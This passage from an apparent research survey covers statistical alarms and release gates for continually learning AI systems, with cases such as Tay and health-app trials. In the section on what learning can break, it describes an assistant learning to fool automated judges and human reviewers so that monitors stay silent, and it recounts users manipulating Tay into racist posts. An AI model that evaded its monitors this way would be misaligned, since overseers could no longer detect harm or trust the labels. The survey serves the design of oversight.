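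Timans and colleagues avoid this by testing whether the expected loss at each step is within the limit, so their hypothesis becomes false as soon as the assistant's rate rises above 1.5%. But their monitor needs labels and, like any single e-process, reacts slowly after a long period within the limit. With 100 labels a day and a bet designed for a 2% rate, it would take nearly three years to detect this rise.

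To solve this, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, without the earlier evidence, and sounding the alarm when any of the tests does. As with CUSUM, the guarantee then covers the average time to a false alarm, not the chance of ever getting one. A CUSUM that compares a 2% rate with the 1.5% limit, and sounds the alarm when its statistic reaches $\ln 100{,}000$, would detect the assistant's rise in about five months.

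Timans and colleagues also show how an alarm could guide restricted use. They run a separate test for every possible setting of a model's decision threshold and discard settings as evidence of excess harm builds up. An operator could use the same method to test settings for the risk score above which an assistant refuses a request. If every setting is discarded, the model itself needs changing. But the guarantee applies to each setting separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever setting looks best.

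### Separating harmful change from harmless change

Some alarms test for any change in the data, which can produce many unnecessary warnings. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If its patients become somewhat younger, the data change, but the model may do better because it has seen many young patients and their risk is easier to predict.

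WATCH measures how unusual each new case is compared with earlier cases. If nothing has changed, a new case is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so no one can expect to profit by betting on its rank. When new patients tend to be younger, WATCH gives more weight to earlier young patients, which keeps the comparison fair and the alarm silent. The alarm sounds if the new patients are unlike any in the model's earlier data, such as a much older group, or if patients of the same age start having different outcomes.

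A second monitor tracks only the patients' characteristics. If the main alarm sounds but this monitor's doesn't, the relationship between those characteristics and outcomes has probably changed, for example because a new infection is worse in children. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory, which had left out a key assumption, but they say this doesn't affect their experiments.

WATCH distinguishes between kinds of change in the world, and its basic version assumes the model is fixed. If the model keeps learning, its predictions can make cases look unusual even when neither the patients nor their illnesses have changed. An operator would then need a frozen copy of the model to tell changes in the model from changes in the world.

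### When the operator keeps changing the system

Operators change systems too, often because the monitoring results look bad. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) designed an alarm that permits such changes. They study a question-answering service in which a language model uses retrieved documents to choose a set of possible answers. A miss is a set that leaves out the correct answer. Before each new version goes live, the operator uses freshly labeled questions to estimate an upper limit on its miss rate, which Dubey and Huo call a certificate.

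If the operator allows each certificate a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 100 independent certificates is wrong is more than 99%. Dubey and Huo therefore divide a single error budget among all the certificates, including any that the operator calculates and then discards. They also require the operator to choose each version before drawing the questions that test it, and to fix the limit before seeing the next live question.

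The skeptic's wealth then runs through all the versions without restarting:

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\left(1 + \lambda_t (M_t - b_t)\right)$$

$M_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, $b_t$ is the certified limit for the version in use, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. If the alarm sounds when this wealth reaches $1/\delta_e$, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most $\delta_e + \delta_{\text{cal}}$, where $\delta_{\text{cal}}$ is the allowed chance of wrong certificates. This bound holds no matter how often or why the operator changes the system.

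One test of the alarm replayed the scores that a small language model, Qwen2.5, had given to multiple-choice questions. In runs with a switch, the questions changed to a single subject after the first 500. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a clearly harmful switch, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless switch or no switch. It was weaker near the limit. When misses in artificial data rose from 10% to 12.3%, it detected 60% of the rises, compared with more than 90% for a CUSUM that was given the new rate in advance.

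Breaking the rules raised error rates above their targets. When the operator replaced the model with a smaller one but kept the old model's settings, the miss rate was 15.4%. With fresh labels for the new model, it was 8.9%, below the 10% target. In another test, setting the limit after seeing each outcome raised the false-alarm rate to 15%, three times the allowed rate.

Certificates need a lot of labels. In the test with the smaller model, the operator aimed for a miss rate of 10% but had only 100 fresh questions, so the certified limit was 17.5%, and the alarm is designed to ignore a rise to 17%. The problem would be much worse for an assistant that updates every five hours. With 100 labels a day, reviewers could label only about 21 replies from each version. Even if none were harmful, the 95% upper limit would be 13%, which is useless for a system meant to stay near 1%. An operator in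 this position could instead set one absolute limit for all versions. This needs no certificates, because the alarm then tests whether the system does too much harm, whichever version is running.

### Advice that changes its own results

A label can also mislead because the system influenced it, an effect researchers call performativity. For example, a hospital model may predict that a patient will probably return within 30 days. If the doctor then arranges an early follow-up appointment and the patient stays well, the prediction looks wrong even though it was useful.

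Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 200 patients has a 50% risk of returning. Doctors arrange follow-up for all of them, which halves the risk, so 50 return instead of 100. An alarm that compares predictions with outcomes would indicate that the model had predicted twice the true risk. But 50 patients would also return if the true risk was 25% and the follow-up did nothing, so the outcomes alone can't show whether the model was wrong.

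If doctors leave ten of the 200 without follow-up, those ten provide some evidence. About five will return if the model is right, and two or three if it isn't. However, doctors may have chosen the patients who looked healthiest. The operator can correct for this by estimating each patient's chance of getting no follow-up and giving more weight to those of the ten for whom that chance was low. But if each of the ten represents 20 patients, one more return changes the estimated rate by ten percentage points. Doctors also leave fewer patients without follow-up as they come to trust the model more.

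A model's prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* that hospitals may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom a model has classified as high-risk.

Researchers compared ways to monitor such a model, using simulated patients whose risks suddenly changed. Some alarms tracked how often the model's yes-or-no predictions were right, on average or within particular groups. Others checked whether its risk estimates were too extreme for any group. The researchers tested each alarm on data from patients whose doctors chose treatments freely and on data from patients whose treatment was partly random. They also tested an alarm that ignored the effect of treatment.

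The naive alarm was fastest when the risks changed for all patients, but only because the effect of treatment had made the model look bad before anything changed. In other simulations it was among the slowest. Of the alarms that allowed for treatment, those that checked for overconfident estimates consistently detected the most changes. Randomizing treatment helped in some cases and slowed detection in others. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence in ordinary hospital data is a reasonable choice for this model. This avoids randomizing treatment, but it assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes.

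*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a CUSUM based on a similar idea. It uses only patients who got standard care and checks whether those with the same predicted risk still have the same outcomes as before. If doctors base their treatment decisions only on the prediction, the standard-care patients with a predicted risk of, for example, 50% are representative of all patients with that prediction. The method also works if doctors use other information, as long as the resulting distortion stays the same throughout monitoring. The alarm limits come from alpha-spending, so this CUSUM needs a planned end date.

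In their simulations, greater trust in the model generally delayed the alarm. When trust was high, a CUSUM that gave more weight to patients who were likely to be treated never detected the change, even though the researchers gave it the true treatment probabilities. The new method still detected it in some runs.

They also studied models that kept retraining, and describe monitoring and retraining as competitors. After a small change in patients' risks, retraining quickly corrected the model and delayed the alarm for a long time, but after a large change it was too slow to delay the alarm much. This seems to be the right behavior, since the alarm should not go off if retraining has already corrected the model.

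Their test on real data gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The model predicted nausea after surgery, using records from 2,434 patients at one medical center. When they froze the model and started monitoring in December 2019, the alarm sounded in late 2020, during the pandemic. When they kept retraining it and started monitoring in October 2020, no alarm sounded. But the second test began after most of that year's disruption, so the two aren't directly comparable. The retrained model also remained poor. Its chance of ranking a patient who got sick above one who didn't rose from 54% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%.

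Performativity is more dangerous when the system learns from the same outcomes the alarm uses. Suppose an assistant tells people with certain chest pains to call an ambulance, and most of them get treatment in time. Few die, so the warnings look excessive. If the assistant trains on those outcomes, it may stop giving the warnings.

### What learning can break

Most of these guarantees require a loss with a fixed maximum, because otherwise one disaster that nobody has seen yet could outweigh any number of good outputs. A scale from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, but every harm scored 1 counts as equally bad. If the operator gives a serious injury a loss of 1 and the assistant's mistakes later start killing people instead, the average loss doesn't change. The operator can leave room at the top of the scale for worse harms, but then each injury counts for less.

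The alarms of Podkopaev and Ramdas and of Schirmer and colleagues also assume that cases are independent of one another. A learning assistant can break this assumption by changing who uses it and what they ask next. For example, people who like flattery may come back more often. The test that Timans and colleagues use allows each case to depend on everything that happened before.

Learning can most easily spoil signals that come from the model itself. TENT is a simple example because it trains directly on the certainty that the alarm measures. An assistant that learns from approval may also learn to sound confident, since people often like confident answers. Recalculating the alarm's cutoff on stored examples solved the problem for image classifiers. But it may not work for a model that behaves well on those examples and badly on requests that resemble its recent training data, as the fine-tuned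 models described earlier did.

Random samples with human labels are harder for the assistant to corrupt. If it learns to fool an automated judge, reviewers will find harm that the judge missed, and the method of Zhang and colleagues corrects the estimate. But if it learns to fool the reviewers as well, their labels will show little harm, and none of the alarms described here will go off, even though their guarantees still hold. The operator can reduce this risk by following some users long enough to see what happens to them, though labels based on these outcomes come late and the assistant's advice may have changed the outcomes.

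Learning can also produce a kind of harm that the original definition leaves out. An operator can't add this harm to the existing count and keep the same guarantee, because the guarantee requires choosing what to count before seeing the results. The operator can instead start a second alarm for the new harm, with its own share of the error budget, and count only replies given from then on. The earlier cases are still a good reason to pause learning immediately.

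## Tests of gates that check each update before release

A gate is a test that each proposed update must pass before release. It can stop a bad version before anyone uses it, whereas an alarm needs evidence from live use and so can sound only after users have received harmful replies. With a gate, the operator also assumes that a new version is unacceptable until tests show that it is good enough, rather than assuming that the running system is acceptable until there is enough evidence of harm. A gate can fail by approving a bad update or by rejecting a good one.

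A gate usually allows an update to perform slightly worse than the version it replaces. No finite test can prove that a new version is exactly as good as the old one, and an operator may accept slightly lower accuracy in a much cheaper version. Trial statisticians set a noninferiority margin, which is the largest loss of performance at which the new version still counts as no worse than the old. A single loss within a small margin does little damage, but these losses can add up when a system is updated hundreds of times.

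### How small losses add up

Bio-creep is the gradual decline that happens when each new version only has to be almost as good as the one before. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may be compared with the latest one approved. Feng and colleagues simulated the same problem in medical software that diagnoses disease. They tracked its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it correctly identifies as sick) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy). An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five points on either measure and improved at least one.

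The simulated manufacturer proposed updates that each lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each update is acceptable compared with the version just before it, but every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. If all of them pass, both measures are 12.5 points lower after 20 updates, which takes about four days at one update every five hours. This can happen without the manufacturer intending it, for example if it is only trying to make the software cheaper by using fewer inputs.

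The researchers compared several approval policies in this simulation and others. In one simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In another, every proposal improved both measures by four points.

| Policy | Final sensitivity after slow decline | Bad approvals per 15 steps when quality rises and falls | Average sensitivity when every update is a large improvement |
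|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 15 | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 0.02 | 77.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 6.3 | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 0 | 75.3% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 0 | 68.2% |

A bad approval here means approving an update that is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved version. The table gives the highest average number of bad approvals in any 15 steps. In the slow decline, comparing each update with the latest version let sensitivity fall by about seven points. Comparing with the first version prevented most of that loss, but it doesn't protect later improvements. When quality rose and fell, the software's final sensitivity was 74.9% under this policy and 79.9% when updates had to be acceptable compared with every approved version.

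The strictest comparison delayed good updates, which also harmed patients whose disease the software missed in the meantime. When every update was a large improvement, the final sensitivity was almost the same as with approving everything (80.1% and 80.3%), but the average over the whole run was 3.7 points lower. The gap in average sensitivity was larger in a simulation where the manufacturer kept retraining one model on a growing set of data. The average was 82.5% with the strictest comparison and 92.2% with no gate, although the final versions were again nearly equal.

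### Spending and earning an error allowance

Even a gate that compares each update with every approved version will sometimes approve a bad update by chance, and these errors accumulate. Feng and colleagues limit them with alpha-investing. Each test uses up some of the manufacturer's allowed chance of error, and the manufacturer can regain some of it.

Under their strictest policy, the manufacturer starts with an allowance of 0.2 expected bad approvals and regains the part used on a test once that test is more than 15 steps old. This seems strict for software that changes every month, but an assistant updated every five hours would go through 15 steps in about three days, so the same policy would allow more than 20 bad approvals a year.

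A longer window would lower that number but leave a smaller allowance for each test. If the window never ends, the manufacturer never regains any of its allowance, which shrinks until hardly any good update can pass, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

Another policy adds a further 0.2 to the manufacturer's allowance each time a version proves better than the last one that set a new standard. A version that only falls within the margin adds nothing, because otherwise a manufacturer could build up its allowance by switching back and forth between two similar versions. In the simulation with large improvements, the reward raised average sensitivity only from 75.3% to 75.7%. Feng and colleagues conclude that an automatic gate can't both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest using an automatic gate for routine changes and having experts do a full review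 every couple of years.

The researchers also tested the strictest policy on a changing population, a case it isn't designed for. The proposed updates were always worse on average but looked better at certain times. The software ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for software that never changed.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, therefore tried a gate that learns how readily to approve updates. It combines many approval strategies, some quick and some slow, and gives more weight to those that have worked best on recent labeled data. The deployed system can also abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty. If a wrong prediction carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining a penalty of 0.1, the expected average penalty stays below 0.1 plus a small margin, even if every proposed update is bad. In simulations,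 the system abstained more when performance often dropped and adopted updates quickly when conditions were stable.

However, the guarantee requires a known limit on how much conditions can change from one step to the next. It also covers only the average, so a system could meet it over a year despite a dangerous week. If an assistant abstains by passing questions to a doctor, the operator also has to decide how many minutes of the doctor's time are worth using to prevent one injury.

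### A finite budget for unlimited updates

An operator can limit the chance of ever approving a bad update without knowing how many updates there will be. If the total error budget is $\delta$, the operator gives update $r$ the share

$$\delta_r = \frac{6}{\pi^2 r^2}\,\delta$$

The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, so the shares add up to $\delta$. The chance of at least one bad approval is at most the sum of the chances at each update, regardless of how many updates there are or how they depend on one another. Unlike alpha-spending, this method needs no planned end.

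The shares shrink quickly. The hundredth update gets $6/(\pi^2 \times 10{,}000)$, or about 0.006% of the budget, and a system that updates every five hours reaches its hundredth update in about three weeks. If the whole budget is 5%, the test's chance of wrongly approving that update must be no more than about 1 in 330,000.

The number of labeled replies needed to test an update grows much more slowly than $1/\delta_r$. Suppose the gate has to show that a new version's rate of harmful replies is below 2%, and the true rate is 1%. A skeptic starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the rate is 2% or more. The version passes if she reaches $1/\delta_r$ dollars, which is 33 dollars at the first update and about 330,000 at the hundredth. Because her winnings compound, she needs only 3.6 times as many labeled replies to make 10,000 times as much money.

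| Update | Time to reach it | Share of the budget | Replies to label, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 61% | 1,100 |
| 10 | 2 days | 0.6% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 0.006% | 4,100 |
| 1,000 | 7 months | 0.00006% | 5,500 |
| 10,000 | 6 years | 0.0000006% | 7,000 |

The number of replies needed for a test grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta_r$, so each tenfold increase in the number of updates adds about 1,500 replies. The bigger problem for the assistant is that even the first test is large. At 100 labels a day, reviewers would take 11 days to test the first update and 41 to test the hundredth.

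The logarithm also describes only the effect of the shrinking budget. If the gate requires each update to improve on the last, the test has to grow further because improvements usually get smaller, and so harder to detect, as a system gets better.

If the number of labels per test can't increase, the gate eventually stops approving updates. With 2,000 labels per update, after about 4,500 updates, or two and a half years, a version would fail even if all 2,000 of its tested replies were harmless. Most good versions would start failing long before that. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) prove a general form of this result in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. The expected number of approvals is finite if the error budget is finite and there is a fixed limit on how strongly each new batch of evidence can favor an update.

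### What the recent gates guarantee

The Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will be useful. Nobody can supply such proofs for a modern AI system, so Wu and colleagues use statistical tests instead. Their gate freezes each proposed version, sets aside part of a fixed error budget for the test, and compares the proposal with the current version on newly drawn examples. Each test uses up its share of the budget even if the proposal fails. The procedure guarantees a limit on the chance of ever accepting an update that doesn't improve the system.

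In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a method for calculating integrals. A quick check on eight examples accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The full gate accepted no such changes, and the final settings solved 77.7% of the problems instead of 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test of each update did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons.

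Wu and colleagues found a clearer difference between the two in artificial data. The lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with a bad update from 3–4% to about 0.2%. However, almost all the bad updates it kept out had no effect, and the final systems were worse because the gate also rejected more improvements. A guarantee against non-improving updates can therefore make the final system worse without preventing much harm.

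*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a gate for agents that rewrite their own instructions, limits the error on each proposed change separately. It gives the old and new versions the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. A hypothetical skeptic starts with $1, which grows by half each time only the new version is right and falls by half each time only the old version is right. The agent adopts the change if the money reaches $20, which takes at least eight questions that only the new version gets right.

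The usual alternative is a greedy gate, which accepts any change that scores higher on a small test. In one set of experiments, small language models working on mathematics were offered one useful change among many useless ones. Between 30% and 42% of the changes the greedy gate accepted were not improvements, while PACE accepted only the useful change. When no real improvement was available, the greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. These results come from only three to five runs of each experiment. PACE also limits the chance of error to 5% for each proposal but sets no limit over a whole deployment, so an assistant with 1,752 proposed updates a year could adopt as many as 88 bad ones.

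TRUST, described in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. Each accepted update makes more of the error budget available for later tests, much as in alpha-investing. A language model reads each proposal and sets how much of the error budget to use on it. It must do this before the test begins, so a poor choice may waste some of the budget but can't invalidate the guarantee.

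Gao and colleagues compared several gates on agents that answered questions or wrote code. They used two language models and three benchmarks, with 30 proposals per run and five runs of each combination. These are averages over all six combinations:

| Gate | What it limits | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Real improvements accepted | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 |
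| PACE | Error on one proposal | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | Share of bad updates | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, less strict version | Any bad update ever | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |

TRUST reduced the share of inferior updates from 45.59% to 2.78% and still produced the largest gain. Its formal guarantee was much weaker. With the settings in this experiment, it only ensured that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates would lower the score by ten points or more. PACE had no guarantee for the whole run, but its error rate was lower in practice because it accepted fewer updates.

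The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted almost no updates because the tests were small. With 200 questions, a 5% error budget and the simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe, the first update would have to score about 19 points above the current version to be accepted, and the hundredth about 36 points.

A limit on the share of bad updates seems reasonable when mistakes are small and easy to reverse. It works poorly for severe harm, because 20 useful updates don't make up for one that teaches an assistant to give deadly advice. It also allows more bad updates as good ones accumulate. If an assistant adopts 1,000 updates, a 5% limit allows 50 bad ones.

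### A fixed limit on harm

Continual validation tests whether each version meets an absolute standard. Sun, Zeng and Wang designed it for AI systems that analyze data and reach a yes-or-no conclusion (*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, 2026). In one of their examples, the system decides whether a copy of a drug delivers the same dose to the body as the original. Wrongly declaring the two equivalent (a false positive) could lead to patients getting a drug that doesn't work properly.

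The gate freezes each proposed version and runs it on newly simulated studies in which the correct answer is always no. It counts how often the version returns yes and calculates an upper limit on the false-positive rate. The version passes only if this limit is at most 4.52% in every kind of study. The threshold is below the target rate of 5% to allow for a 0.5% chance of ever approving a version whose false-positive rate exceeds 4.52%. The formula with $\pi^2$ divides most of that 0.5% among updates.

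Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. With no gate, the false-positive rate reached 0.098 in the drug example and 0.183 in another, where the system decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app. With continual validation, the rate was at most 0.045 in both. The approved versions' ability to detect real effects was 82% and 96% of what an ideal gate would have allowed.

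Another gate in the experiment checked only whether each update got better at detecting real effects. It approved versions that broke the 5% limit in every run of the drug example and in 95% of runs of the shopping example, where the rate reached 0.817. This happened because a system that reports effects more often finds more real ones but also reports more false ones. Similarly, a gate that tests only whether an assistant has become more helpful could favor versions that answer dangerous questions.

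In one run, feedback from continual validation led Claude to a better proposal. Claude first suggested checking the shopping results every day, but this raised the false-positive rate to 17%, and the gate rejected the update. Claude then wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only with very strong evidence and adjusted the limit for the final day. It resembles the stopping rules that statisticians developed for interim analyses of clinical trials.

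For the assistant, this kind of gate seems better than one that compares each version with the last. An absolute limit prevents bio-creep, because a version can't pass just by being only slightly worse than one that was already too harmful. Updates that leave the harm rate unchanged can also pass, so the operator doesn't use the error budget to prove improvements that users may not need.

But continual validation depends on easily getting correct answers for many test cases. For a version whose true false-positive rate is one percentage point below the limit, the paper's formula requires about 24,000 simulated studies of each kind at the first update and 58,000 at the hundredth. A computer can generate these because the simulator determines the correct answer for each study. No simulator can reliably determine whether an AI assistant's reply would have injured someone, so the assistant's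 operator would need human reviewers or an automated judge, which could itself be wrong.

### Using the same test again

Most operators can't collect thousands of new test cases every five hours, so they reuse old ones. Even if the developer never sees the answers, each pass or fail reveals something about the test, and later updates can gradually adapt to its peculiarities. In an extreme case that Sun and colleagues describe, a version passes because it gives the right answer to every stored case, even though it gives the wrong answer to everything else.

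One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that the possible histories then form a tree, with two branches after one result and four after two. If the operator corrects for every test in the tree, the guarantee holds whichever path the developer takes. Ten updates give 1,023 possible tests, and 100 give about $10^{30}$. If every test gets an equal share of the error budget, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of updates rather than to its logarithm.

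The paper reduces this drawback partly by reusing the error budget. An operator can use the whole 5% on the first update and, if it passes, use the same 5% on the next. The chance of ever approving a bad update is still at most 5%, because the first bad update has at most a 5% chance of passing and a failure ends the sequence. But if each good update has a 90% chance of passing, a sequence of good updates lasts for only about nine approvals on average. The operator can keep some of the budget for updates after a failure, but the tests before the failure must then be stricter.

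*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes REUSE, which saves data by counting possible histories according to how many updates passed. There are far fewer ways for exactly five of 99 updates to pass than for any number to pass. If five of the first 99 updates passed, a reused test for the hundredth needs between two and three times as much data as a fresh one.

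In the experiment, a language model proposed changes to a program that identifies types of forest, over 200 rounds and 30 runs. Competing gates accepted up to 20.7% bad changes, while REUSE accepted none and nearly matched the final accuracy of the best of them. A simpler gate that divided its budget equally among all tests and ignored reuse also accepted no bad changes, but it improved the program much less with the smaller test set. The experiment is therefore good evidence for REUSE as a gate, but it doesn't show how much damage reuse does by itself.

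Gao and colleagues instead require stronger evidence when it comes from questions the gate has probably used before. In one of their tests, a large correction for this reuse reduced the share of inferior updates from 23% to zero. However, the operator has to choose the size of the correction, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value from data.

Reusing test data saves less work for a chatbot than for a medical classifier. A confirmed diagnosis stays correct whichever version of the classifier is tested on the scan. A chatbot's operator can reuse the questions, but each new version writes different replies, and someone has to label them.

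A system that can expand itself has another way to pass a reused test. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) give the example of a curve-fitting program that may add a bend whenever its score improves. With enough bends, the curve can pass through every known point and still predict new ones badly. They propose requiring a minimum improvement on separate data and capping the system's complexity based on the amount of data available. The cap would be hard to apply to a language model, which already has billions of adjustable numbers before it starts learning from users.

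### What the tests leave out

A gate can detect only the harms that its test covers. In the drug example, Sun and colleagues checked the approved versions in 690 kinds of study that the gate had not used. The false-positive rate stayed within 5% in at least 666 of them, but reached 5.8% in some of the others, where volunteers dropped out for reasons related to their results. The failure was small, but these studies closely resembled the ones in the test. A fixed set of questions could miss much larger failures in a language model that misbehaves only on requests resembling its recent training data.

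If an update must pass a separate test for each kind of harm, each test can use the update's full share of the error budget, because a version that is too harmful in any one way must still get past the test for that harm. An alarm, by contrast, must divide its error budget among the kinds of harm it monitors. The drawback of adding tests to a gate is that it rejects more improvements. If a good version has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten.

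Rare harms remain very difficult to test for, and a shrinking error budget makes the testing harder. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of error, 10,000 tests without a deadly reply show that the rate of such replies is below about 3 in 10,000. The hundredth update gets a much smaller share of the error budget, so the same result shows only that the rate is below 13 in 10,000. The operator would need about 42,000 tests without a deadly reply to lower that limit to 3 in 10,000.

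The experiments provide little evidence about harm to users. PACE measured answers to school mathematics and science questions, REUSE measured forest classification, and TRUST measured question answering and coding. Sun, Zeng and colleagues leave safety measures to future work. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses, so an update could raise the average score and still make the worst outcomes much worse. Continual validation comes closest to measuring harm, but its drug studies were simulated and involved no patients.

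An operator could replace the score in any of these gates with a reviewer's judgment of whether a reply is harmful, and the mathematics would still work. But some harm develops only after release, because it depends on how people respond. An assistant that gradually encourages lonely users to rely on it could pass every test of single replies, because tests on stored questions don't measure whether users become more dependent over time.

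## What happened in systems that learned from real users

Some failures appear only when real people use a system, so operators' reports can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. Public records of at least six systems show what they learned and from whom, how their operators monitored them, and what happened when something went wrong. The systems range from a chatbot that lasted less than a day in 2016 to coding models that could get new weights several times a day.

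### Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to write like a 19-year-old American and to learn from the people who talked to it. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. There is no clear public record of how often Tay updated. Microsoft had prepared safe, standard answers on some sensitive topics, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014.

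Some users soon sent Tay racist and sexist messages, and it publicly posted similar ones. Microsoft started deleting tweets, then suspended the account about 16 hours after the release. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they appeared.

The BBC's *Tay* reported that week that Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. The company had some reason to expect better, because its similar Chinese chatbot, Xiaoice, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. But Xiaoice had different users, and its record turned out to be poor evidence of how people on Twitter would treat Tay.

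Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. Many of its worst tweets came from a feature that let users make it repeat whatever they wrote, and it isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built this in or Tay learned it. Other tweets weren't simple repetition. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, for example, Tay answered that it was made up.

A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay posted about drugs and then got stuck in a loop, tweeting the same sentence several times a second until Microsoft took it down again. An operator who withdraws a system also has to make sure nobody can restart it by mistake.

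### Two health trials with prepared fallbacks

University researchers were much more careful with Oralytics and MiWaves, two phone apps that learn when to send people health advice. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes how they monitored both apps in clinical trials.

Oralytics encouraged 79 people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth better. Each person took part for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushed, a reinforcement learning algorithm decided whether to send a motivational message. The algorithm learned from sensors in electric toothbrushes and updated itself once a week.

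In the spring of 2024, MiWaves tried to help 122 people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis, for 30 days each. Its algorithm also made two decisions a day, but it updated itself daily. It learned from how much people used the app and its suggestions, not from whether they used less cannabis. Engagement is a quick signal, but it could rise without the app helping anyone.

Before the trials began, the researchers listed what might go wrong and gave each problem a color:

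| Level | What it covers | Example | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Harm to participants' experience or to the scientific value of the data | Someone gets far too many messages | Fix immediately |
| Yellow | Anything that stops the algorithm from learning or personalizing its decisions | The algorithm crashes | Use a fallback and fix soon |
| Green | Anything that later analysts need to know | A fault affected certain people on certain days | Record the details |

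MiWaves checked for red problems automatically and was set up to email staff if it found one. The Oralytics team had less time to build its system, so staff checked by hand.

Oralytics had three fallbacks, which are procedures agreed in advance that take over when something fails. Every morning, its algorithm planned each person's messages for that day and the next 69 days, and the app saved the plan on their phone. If the app lost contact with the central software, it followed the last saved plan. If the algorithm couldn't make a plan, each message had a 50% chance of going out. If new data were missing or garbled, the algorithm stored what it had but didn't learn from it.

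MiWaves had similar fallbacks. When its algorithm didn't respond, other software sent each message with a 50% chance. When an update failed, the previous version kept running. These procedures downgraded some problems from red to yellow, because participants still got reasonable treatment while engineers made repairs.

Most of the faults were technical. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice, and engineers had it running again by the next day. It also lost contact with its database three times, and the team had not yet found the reasons when it published its results. The MiWaves server ran low on memory twice, which crashed the algorithm and its database. The team added memory and an automatic warning, which went off once later in the trial.

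A fallback that starts only when software fails can't help when the software keeps running but does the wrong thing. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm didn't receive this information. It then mixed up the remaining participants, so one person could get the treatment it had chosen for another. The team fixed this within a day.

In Oralytics, the central software didn't wait for the algorithm to finish every plan, so it sent some participants blank plans. Staff noticed that only a few participants had messages scheduled, and the problem was over by the next business day. The team classified it as a "green" problem because the learning algorithm itself was working correctly.

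Neither trial ever found that the algorithm had sent an unreasonable number of messages. Two trials are too few to show that such failures are rare, because even with no failures in either, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar trials that would have one is about 78%. These algorithms also had little opportunity to do harm, since they could only choose whether to send a message, and the researchers limited how strongly they could favor either choice. Every participant had the learning version, so the trials couldn't directly compare it with a frozen copy.

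A 50% chance of sending a message is a safe fallback for these apps because sending one and not sending one are both nearly harmless. An assistant that answers medical questions can't safely choose its answers at random, so its operator would need to fall back on a tested frozen copy or a fixed reply that refers people to a doctor. The operator would also need an alarm to trigger the fallback, because a model can give dangerous advice without crashing.

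To investigate a fault afterward, the operator has to know the system's exact state when the fault occurred. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, recommend that researchers check that they can recover this state by loading a past version of the algorithm from the logs, giving it the same inputs, and confirming that it makes the same decision. Knowing the past state matters more for a learning system, because a small fault can affect the data it learns from and so change later versions.

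### Cursor's Tab and Composer

Cursor, the coding company that can release a new checkpoint every five hours, has published accounts of two models that it retrains on programmers' reactions. The smaller one, Tab, predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

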